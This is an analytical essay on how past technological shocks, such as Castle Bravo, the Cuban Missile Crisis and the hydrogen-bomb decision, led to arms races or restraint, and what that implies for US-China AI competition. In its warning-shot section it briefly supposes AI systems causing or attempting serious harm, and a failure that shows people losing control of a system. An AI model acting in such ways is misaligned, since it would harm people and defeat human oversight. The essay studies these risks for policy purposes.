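# When Technological Disasters Led to Arms Races Instead of Restraint, and What Decides It for AI

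## Shocks, securitization and arms races: the terms and how to judge a case

A technological shock is a sudden event that makes a technology's danger or power visible to governments. The use of poison gas in the First World War was one, and in 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 was another. It alarmed Americans, and the United States responded by expanding its missile and space programmes. Why have similar shocks led to treaties in some cases and build-ups in others? Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical question, because a serious AI incident could push the United States and China towards common limits or towards a faster race.

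### Four kinds of shock

An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as the Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986. An attack is deliberate harm outside open war, such as the cyberattacks that knocked Estonian government and bank websites offline in 2007. Horrific use in war shows what a weapon does to people on a battlefield, as the German chlorine attack at Ypres did in 1915. The last kind is a rival's success, and Sputnik is the standard example.

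Sputnik was a shock but not a disaster, since it killed nobody and damaged nothing. It frightened Americans because the rocket that put it into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent. A study limited to disasters would leave out Sputnik and much of the other evidence on how governments behave when a rival pulls ahead.

An accident makes the technology itself look dangerous to governments, at home as much as abroad, while a rival's success makes the rival look dangerous and the technology worth having. The effect of an attack falls somewhere between, and depends largely on attribution, which means establishing what caused an incident, who was responsible and whether they intended it. Until investigators settle that, one government may treat the incident as an accident while another treats it as an attack. People often call a shock a "warning shot" if it stops short of catastrophe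 but shows a larger danger to come.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The number of deaths alone does not determine what governments treat as a threat. Suppose a country builds a coal-fired power plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year on the other side. The neighbouring government may protest or negotiate, but it is very unlikely to bomb the plant. If the same country fired a missile across the border and killed five people, an air strike on the launch site would be a serious option.

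Securitization theory offers an explanation of that difference. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Securitization is the process by which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and others accept that the threat justifies extraordinary measures. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes the steps. A speaker, usually a political leader but possibly a bureaucracy or a pressure group, names something that must survive, called the referent object, and what threatens it. The speaker needs an audience, such as voters or a parliament, to accept this claim. If the audience accepts both the threat and the remedy, the government can take steps that ordinary politics would have blocked. Until then, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", which can fail. Its chances depend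 on the circumstances and the speaker's standing.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows all the parts of securitization. In spring 2020 President Trump told Americans that the country was at war with "an invisible enemy" and invoked Pearl Harbor. The nation was the referent object and the virus was the threat. On 2 April he issued an order that put two cabinet secretaries in charge of coordinating the production of medical supplies. Baele and Thomson note that Sweden's leaders resisted the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility instead.

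The choice of referent object, meaning who or what is to be protected, matters a great deal for restraint and racing. A speaker may call for protecting the nation, usually from a rival state (national securitization), or all of humanity, usually from the technology itself (humanity macrosecuritization). Some talk of a race fits neither definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper, quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Taken alone, the slogan describes a contest but contains no mention of a threat to survival and no call for exceptional powers.

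The theory has some weaknesses for historical work. Critics complain that its users rarely explain how they chose the speeches they analyse. It also grew out of European democracies, and an audience is harder to identify in the Soviet Union or China. Vuori argued in 2008 that the theory still works in China if scholars adapt their ideas of the audience and of extraordinary politics. The reasoning can also become circular. If a historian takes a build-up as proof that the audience accepted the threat, that acceptance can no longer explain the build-up. Evidence of acceptance has to come from elsewhere, such as votes, opinion polls or cabinet minutes.

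### The security dilemma

Securitization takes place mostly inside a state, but what that state then does can alarm others, even when it wants only to be safe. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described the general problem that groups living side by side without a common authority gather power because they fear attack, which makes everyone else less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it more precisely: many of the steps a state takes to protect itself reduce the security of others.

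Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British thought its only purpose was to threaten them. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British fleet.

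Fear can also narrow the choices officials consider. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. It favoured building because Britain would be much worse off if Russia alone had a railway. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned a fourth outcome, in which neither side builds.

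The dilemma eases when a state can survive being cheated for a while. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. A shock can suddenly change how dangerous waiting seems. The dilemma also eases when defence is cheaper than attack. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, each round of arming provokes a smaller reply and the competition settles down. Finally, states can arm without alarming one another when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Software often lacks this distinction, because a tool that finds flaws in computer code is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them.

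Still, not every build-up is a mistake. Scharre (2021), drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser, notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that making a rival less secure may deter it. A build-up becomes a problem when the rival responds and both end up no safer than before, or worse off.

### What counts as a race

Racing means speeding up a programme because leaders think a rival is ahead or catching up. That definition depends on motives, which governments can hide or exaggerate, so a numerical test is also useful. The best-known one comes from Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*. As Scharre summarises it, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. The growth must happen in two or more states at once and come from their rivalry rather than domestic causes.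 The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies.

Wallace measured past arms races by fitting a curve to each great power's spending and multiplying the smoothed growth rates of the two parties to a dispute. Of 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 escalated to war, compared with only 3 of 71 others. The result drew heavy criticism, and *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) reports that critics faulted both the index and the choice of disputes. One difficulty with multiplying is that growth of 20 percent on one side and 5 percent on the other gives the same product as 10 percent on both, though only the latter pair looks much like a mutual race. It is safer to use the 10 percent mark to describe racing and to leave open whether races cause wars.

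By that measure, the United States and China were not in an arms race in 2025. American military spending fell 7.5 percent in real terms, while Chinese spending rose an estimated 7.4 percent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). But the American fall came mainly from a sharp cut in military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending, so it is little evidence of a change in spending on weapons meant to deter China. Germany's spending rose 24 percent and Taiwan's 14 percent, both above the threshold. However, growth in one state's spending is not an arms race unless a comparable rival's spending is growing in the same way.

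The test works worst for software and research, because most AI systems can't be counted the way ships and missiles can, and private companies, not defence ministries, do most of the investing. Scharre used the test in 2021 to argue that there was no AI arms race, citing an estimate of $5 billion in American military AI research for fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. The sums have since grown, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for AI infrastructure alone, about 3 percent of the $1,450 billion total.

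Spending on a single programme can also grow at an arms-race pace while the whole budget does not. The same request includes $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and related logistics. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones a year earlier. The categories do not match exactly, but even without the $13.5 billion for logistics, the new figure is more than twice the earlier total. These figures are only requests. The drone and AI money is in a $350 billion package that Congress had still not passed by 12 November 2026, when Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, described the full defence request as a long shot.

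Some racing does not show up in budgets. Governments can drop safety rules, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an August 2025 article, argues that talk of an AI race has led them to do so. Developers can also skip tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The schedule pressure did not come from a rival, but a race would produce the same kind of shortcut. Evidence of an AI race therefore has to include changes in rules, testing and release dates as well as spending.

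### Degrees of restraint

Restraint is a limit that a state accepts, alone or by agreement, on using, testing, building or spreading a technology. Restraint is stronger when the state gives up more and when its rivals can confirm more of what it has given up.

| Form of restraint | What the state gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Surprise | The 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles |
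| Limits on use | Some uses of a weapon it may still keep | The 1925 Geneva Protocol |
| Limits on testing | Some ways of improving a weapon | The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground |
| Limits on possession | The weapon itself, largely on trust | The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system |
| Verified elimination | The weapon, and secrecy about its destruction | The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors confirmed the destruction of missiles |

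The ranking measures how ambitious an agreement is, not how well it works. A modest agreement that both sides keep can do more good than a total ban that one side secretly breaks. The last two rows differ in verification, which lets each party check on the other. Rivals have often found this the hardest part to accept.

### Three checks for each case

In hindsight, it is easy to credit a shock with whatever came next, so one check is whether the race was already under way. SIPRI finds that Chinese military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, so another rise in the year after an AI incident would prove very little. Faster growth, or a shift of money into the technology that caused the alarm, would be stronger evidence. Similarly, according to Scharre, Germany's interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of French work on them, so competition had begun before anyone had seen their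 effects in battle.

It also helps to judge each case twice, one year after the shock and again after ten. Emergency spending can come quickly and fade, while treaties take time to negotiate. The Geneva Protocol came almost seven years after the armistice of 1918, so anyone judging the response to gas in 1919 would have missed it. But over ten years governments change, wars begin and other technologies arrive, so it is harder to link the outcome to the original shock.

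The last check is whether restraint and racing happened together. After the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere but kept testing underground and building warheads. Labelling this case only as restraint or only as a race would leave out either the build-up or the treaty. Each case therefore needs separate findings on the strongest limit that states accepted and on how fast their programmes moved.

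## The view that a shared fright produces restraint

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act on the technology's worst dangers only after something goes badly wrong. They hope a shared fright will then make it easier for rivals to agree on limits.

The argument starts from the premise that forecasts of harm do little to produce restraint. Those who profit from a risky technology know who they are and would lose from any limit at once, while the harm is uncertain and spread over many people who may never notice it. A visible disaster shows where the harm happened and who suffered it. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* lists several laws that followed one. The Great Smog of London led to Britain's Clean Air Act, a fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Ohio hastened the creation of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and sickness around a chemical dump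 at Love Canal, New York, led to a federal clean-up programme. The essay also gives a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals before many people had felt any harm.

Smog and river fires led to laws within a single country. Rival states need a further reason to restrain themselves, because each would prefer that only the other held back. But some dangers threaten both sides. Fallout from a nuclear test drifts across borders, and a nuclear war could destroy the country that started it. If leaders on both sides come to fear the technology more than they fear each other, each has a reason to accept limits in return for the same limits on its rival. In securitization theory, this means that the referent object, the thing to be protected, becomes humanity instead of the nation.

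### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why governments suddenly act on problems they have ignored for years. In his model, three "streams" develop more or less independently. The first is problems that officials recognise as needing action. The second is solutions, which specialists often work out long before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, made up of the public mood, elections and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Even then, someone has to push a proposal through before attention moves on.

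A shock mostly affects the first stream. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, policy organisations worried about advanced AI saw a window and worked hard to use it. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) judged that the window had been too small for their ambitions. Governments had set up AI safety institutes and held a summit at Bletchley Park in England, but the summit's declaration was not binding.

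Kingdon developed his model from American domestic policy. A treaty between rivals is harder to reach because the policy window has to be open in both countries at once, and the same proposal has to be acceptable to both governments.

### Who expects an AI warning shot

Some early writers on AI safety thought there would be no useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and argues that the view looks weaker now that AI has developed more gradually and unevenly than they assumed. A system that is very good at some tasks and poor at others might cause serious harm, or try to, well before it could cause irreversible harm.

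In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, make the fullest case that a crisis could lead to agreement. They consider binding limits close to impossible at present because the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. They do not wish for a crisis, but they think one could change this. Their examples are frozen financial markets, an autonomous weapon that provokes a deadly response, and a failure that reveals how little control people have over a system.

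In the process they describe, leaders must first present the incident as a collective danger, though they could as easily call it one company's mistake. A few officials or experts then temporarily gain enough authority to get past the people who would normally block action. They need an existing forum or legal power to act through, because crises speed up the use of these but rarely create them. Finally, enough of the important parties must find it in their interest to keep the new rules after the alarm has faded. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the conventions that followed the Chernobyl disaster as a precedent.

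The first of these steps can easily fail. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Yudkowsky complains that after Covid-19, which he calls a synthetic pathogen disaster, about half of the United States turned against vaccines. The origin of the virus is disputed and his figure is rough, but people did draw opposite lessons from the same pandemic. Some sceptics go further and argue that no warning shot could slow a race.

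### Castle Bravo and the nine years to a treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded fifteen megatons, though its designers had expected about six. Fallout fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the zone the Americans had told ships to avoid. All 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Contaminated fish caused alarm across Japan, where a petition against hydrogen bombs gathered about 30 million signatures. On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" to halt tests while governments negotiated disarmament.

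It is hard to imagine a better test of the view, because the harm was visible and crossed borders, the source was known, and a simple proposal was available within five weeks. Yet the Limited Test Ban Treaty did not come until 1963. The Soviet Union did not test a full two-stage hydrogen bomb until late 1955, and neither side wanted to stop while the other might gain from one more series of tests. They also disagreed about verification. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government considered inspection spying.

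The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. In 1962 those two countries together carried out about 175 tests, more than in any other year. Eight years after the *Lucky Dragon*, the fright had produced one pause but no lasting limit on testing. But it had made fallout a political issue, and that affected which tests the superpowers eventually gave up.

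### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The second fright was a near-war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed the missile sites under construction. *The Missiles of October*, a Commentary article written twenty years later, counts launching positions for 24 missiles with a range of 1,100 miles and 12 with twice that range. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and assembled an invasion force in Florida. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

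During the crisis, Kennedy told his brother that the odds of nuclear war were between one in three and even, according to Allison (2022) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Part of the danger came from slow communication. Messages took hours to arrive, so Moscow broadcast its final acceptance over the radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". It was an incident channel, an agreed line through which governments can warn or question each other about an incident. The agreement did not require either side to give up any weapons.

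The test ban followed in August. Kennedy had called for one in a speech at American University in June. The final negotiations in Moscow took less than two weeks because the parties dropped the hardest question, underground tests, and banned only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. The United States and Britain had offered much the same deal in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had refused it. In Kingdon's terms, the politics had changed around a solution that already existed.

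It is less certain how much of that change came from the crisis. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft (2022) argued that the crisis led directly to the treaty, but "in combination with other factors". One such factor was Khrushchev's quarrel with China, which became public in the summer of 1963 and gave him another reason to settle with the West. The sequence fits the idea of a shared fright much better than Castle Bravo does, but it is a single case with more than one plausible cause.

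### The build-up that followed

Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the test ban partly by promising a vigorous underground testing programme, and the United States carried out more than 600 further tests between 1964 and 1992. Missile forces also grew. The table gives the number of launchers at the end of each year for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach one superpower from the other. The figures come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*.

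| Year | American ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 12 | 4 |
| 1961 | 57 | 10 |
| 1962 | 203 | 30 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 |

The Soviet figures rest largely on American intelligence and are approximate. An estimate published by the US State Department put the force at 105 to 120 operational launchers on 1 October 1963, more than the table shows for that December. The 1970 figure can be compared with *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on a Soviet official's papers and lists 1,254 missiles, leaving out the oldest types.

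Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* gives the familiar explanation for this, that the crisis left the Soviets determined never to be humiliated again. Some evidence supports it. Commentary notes that Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Cuba had shown him the importance of long-range missiles. In December 1962, he answered critics of his retreat who dismissed American power as a "paper tiger" by saying that the tiger had "atomic teeth". The timing of the UR-100 missile programme also fits. The Soviet government approved the missile's development in March 1963, five months after the crisis, and by 1970 it made up more than three-quarters of the missiles on Podvig's list.

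But the Soviet Union was already trying to catch up before October 1962. Its shortage of long-range missiles was very probably one reason Khrushchev sent shorter-range ones to Cuba. A 1960 American estimate, reprinted in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, predicted that the Soviet Union would overcome its inferiority mainly by building ICBMs. In September 1961 another *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the US State Department, forecast 75 to 125 operational launchers by mid-1963. Both counts for late 1963 fall within that range, so there is no sign that the build-up in the first year after the crisis was faster than analysts had expected before it.

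The biggest increase came in 1967, when the number of launchers more than doubled and Khrushchev was no longer in power. He had paid for missiles partly by cutting conventional forces, whereas the leaders who overthrew him in 1964 expanded both. Even so, American intelligence concluded in *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (US State Department 1968) that they had generally followed the missile programmes they inherited. The defence industry also played a key part in driving up the numbers, according to the interviewers in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

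Any Soviet government would also have had reason to respond to the American build-up. The United States added more than 850 launchers between 1962 and 1967, under plans that largely predated the crisis. In April 1965 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said that the Soviet leaders had decided "they have lost the quantitative race", but within five years their ICBM force was larger than his country's. The crisis probably made an existing Soviet programme more urgent and harder to cut, but the evidence does not show how many of the missiles were built because of it.

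### Limits during a build-up

Defenders of the 1963 agreements can accept nearly all of this. The hotline was meant to prevent a war by misunderstanding, and the test ban kept most fallout out of the air. Neither depended on the superpowers building fewer missiles. Fallout peaked around 1963 and then declined, although France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. Not Even Past, a history website, describes the agreements and the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a new era of engagement on nuclear issues, during which the wider rivalry persisted.

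Such limits can push competition into areas they don't cover. The 1972 SALT agreement restricted missile launchers but did not stop either side from putting several warheads on each missile. The American ICBM force stayed at 1,054 launchers while its warheads roughly doubled between 1969 and 1975. Podvig found that by the end of the decade, Soviet multiple-warhead missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads. A government that takes a signed agreement as proof that the race is over can be badly surprised, just as McNamara was when he believed it was over without an agreement.

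Still, the hotline proved useful during the build-up in 1967, the year the Soviet ICBM force more than doubled. That June, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean, where Soviet warships were also operating, and used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

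## The view that rivalry turns a shock into a race

The Cuban crisis left both superpowers afraid of the same war, yet both went on building missiles. *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, a dissertation by the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, offers a theory of why states so often respond to a common danger by competing. Sears defended it in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023) and died five months later. Other scholars have since extended and criticised his work.

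### From a common danger to a contest between nations

Sears starts from the fact that no government can act for humanity as a whole, so if people create something that could end civilisation, the great powers have to decide together whether to respond. In a separate paper he defined a great power as a state that could threaten humankind's existence, and counted only China, Russia and the United States.

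The remedies depend on whether speakers call for protecting all of humanity (humanity macrosecuritization) or the nation (national securitization). People who fear the technology want mutual limits, inspections and some loss of sovereignty, while people who fear the rival want secrecy, military strength and a faster programme. A government can't slow a programme down and speed it up at the same time, so it has to put one fear first.

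The great powers can put humanity's protection first only if they agree that the danger is real and that it matters more than their quarrels. Sears argues that under rivalry they usually fail to agree, because each fears the other more than it fears the technology. He adds that the outcome also depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat.

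He examined ten cases and counted four as full or partial successes: limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, the ban on biological weapons, the protection of the ozone layer, and the response to warnings in the 1980s that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". He counted the other six as failures: the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. He studied three of the ten in depth, which were atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

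Three of the four successes concerned weapons and came during the Cold War, so rivalry does not rule out cooperation. The environmental failures fit the theory less well. Cutting emissions and saving species cost money, and other countries share the benefit, so even friendly governments are tempted to leave the work to each other.

### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb is the theory's strongest case. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. For a few months, powerful leaders supported the idea that humanity needed protection from the weapon. The American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control in November. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly, with Soviet support, used its first resolution to set up a commission to work out how to achieve it.

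An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the most detailed proposal. Its members saw that inspection alone was not enough, because plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and an inspector cannot see what a government intends. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country caught with such a plant of its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for, and other countries would have time to react.

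Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented an amended version to the commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch had added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

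Each plan's order of steps favoured the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have had foreign officials survey Soviet territory while the Americans still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have had the Americans give up their monopoly with no means of checking that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

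Neither government had waited for the talks. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb on a small scale since 1943, and Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the negotiations. All of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The war had upset the balance of power, the scientists who wanted international control were losing influence in Washington, and neither leader put the danger to humanity first. Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan.

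Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, explain the same talks differently. They argue that an attempt to protect humanity tends to become an attempt to change the system of sovereign states, as with the Baruch Plan, which would have put mines and factories under a world authority. Officials who work within that system tend to decide instead that humanity can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find the same way of thinking in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. Their explanation doesn't depend on hostility between great powers, so it fits the environmental failures better than Sears's does.

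### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Nobody died, but the test came nearly four years before mid-1953, the date American intelligence had thought most likely. An American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris a few days later, and Truman announced the news on 23 September.

Officials in Washington debated whether to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb, which nobody yet knew how to make. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers. All eight who met in October, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the crash programme. Six warned that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light"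 and suggested that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

Fermi and Rabi believed that if the Soviet Union cheated by testing a hydrogen bomb, the United States could probably detect the test from a distance and would have enough ordinary atomic bombs to retaliate. Their proposal therefore avoided the intrusive inspections that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. The military chiefs worried instead that the Soviet Union might have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not.

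Truman met his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By one participant's later account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, the advisers said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. The Americans tested a hydrogen device in November 1952.

This is very close to what Sears would expect. The advisers had warned in writing of the danger to humanity, and Truman set their warning aside because of what a rival might do. However, the Soviet test did not start the American build-up. According to declassified figures, the American stockpile had already grown from 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to 170 at the end of 1949. It is also unclear whether a pledge would have worked. Soviet scientists had begun research on a hydrogen bomb by 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint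 as a trick or a sign of weakness.

### Why the bomb stayed

Rivalry can explain why both countries built these weapons, but it explains less well why they kept thousands of them after the Cold War ended. Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why they did. In the 1940s, Rendall writes, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their armed forces, alliances and war plans around the bomb. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people often agree on its dangers only after they have come to depend on it.

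Many people also believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though far more destructive if one does break out. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year. The risk is then about 8 percent over a president's eight years in office and about 63 percent over a century. People alive today get most of the benefit, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. The next generation faces the same choice and has the same reason to keep the weapons.

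Rendall doesn't think voters consciously reason like this. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. Such a war seems far off to them, and they think they can do nothing about it.

If Rendall is right, the timing of a shock matters a great deal. Governments may still disagree about how dangerous the technology is when a shock comes early, but if it comes late, they may depend on the technology too much to give it up even if they agree about the danger. Rendall thinks AI might follow the same path, though he is more cautious about AI than about nuclear weapons.

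### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within the decade. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". In Sears's terms this is national securitization, with China as the threat. Aschenbrenner also feared that humanity might destroy itself, but he thought an American lead was the best way to prevent it.

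Critics replied that such writing helps create the race it describes. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already warned that talk of a race, as well as a real one, could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, thought American officials might adopt the assumptions in Aschenbrenner's essays and Chinese officials would then copy the Americans. He was not worried that Xi Jinping would read the essays himself. He cited genetics as evidence, since Western governments had shown no interest in a race there and China had not started one. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, a court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania reports that Aschenbrenner acknowledged the trade-off in an interview and hoped that more Americans than Chinese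 would read him.

American officials began to talk this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The Trump administration later put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. Neither document proves that Aschenbrenner persuaded anyone, since AI companies were making similar arguments. The companies also stood to gain from avoiding regulation, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the claim that AI leadership is a matter of national security as a nearly irresistible argument against it.

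Such talk is less evident on the Chinese side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was created and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing AGI race is mainly between American companies. Even American policy has been inconsistent, because Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China.

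Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone writes about it. In the 1991 Gulf War, a technological lead of 20 or 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two might be just as decisive. Any government that understood this would compete, and China had the means. It could already make adequate chips, had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, and could steal the rest from poorly guarded American laboratories.

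He also argued against seeking a treaty first. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a single secret programme could undo the agreement. By the time both governments feared AI enough to want limits, they would also understand what they stood to lose by falling behind. He therefore wanted the United States to build a lead of about two years, use some of that time for safety work, and offer China a deal once it was clear who would win.

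The history of the bomb supports him on one point, since Stalin had seen what happened to Hiroshima and did not need an American essay to persuade him to build one. American chip controls, which began in 2022, had also given Chinese officials a reason to worry before *Situational Awareness* appeared. The rivalry therefore existed before the essays, though they may have made it worse.

His plan for using the lead is less convincing. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. A government that has treated a technology as essential to survival may find it very hard to slow down, even when it is well ahead. A rival that expected to lose everything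 might also attack first. Aschenbrenner concedes in a note that countries would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI data centres before the enemy's advantage became permanent.

### Explaining failure without defining it

Sears's explanation of failure comes close to repeating his definition of it. He defines a failure as a case where someone with standing warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger. He argues that this happened because the great powers did not agree that the threat called for extraordinary action, but governments that see no need for such action will rarely take it.

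Like securitization theory in general, this view needs separate evidence of what leaders feared. The hydrogen bomb case has some, because both the scientists' warnings and the military's fears were written down before Truman decided. It is much harder to judge how much the warnings of nuclear winter contributed to the superpowers' later arsenal cuts, because a reforming Soviet leader had also come to power and the Cold War was ending.

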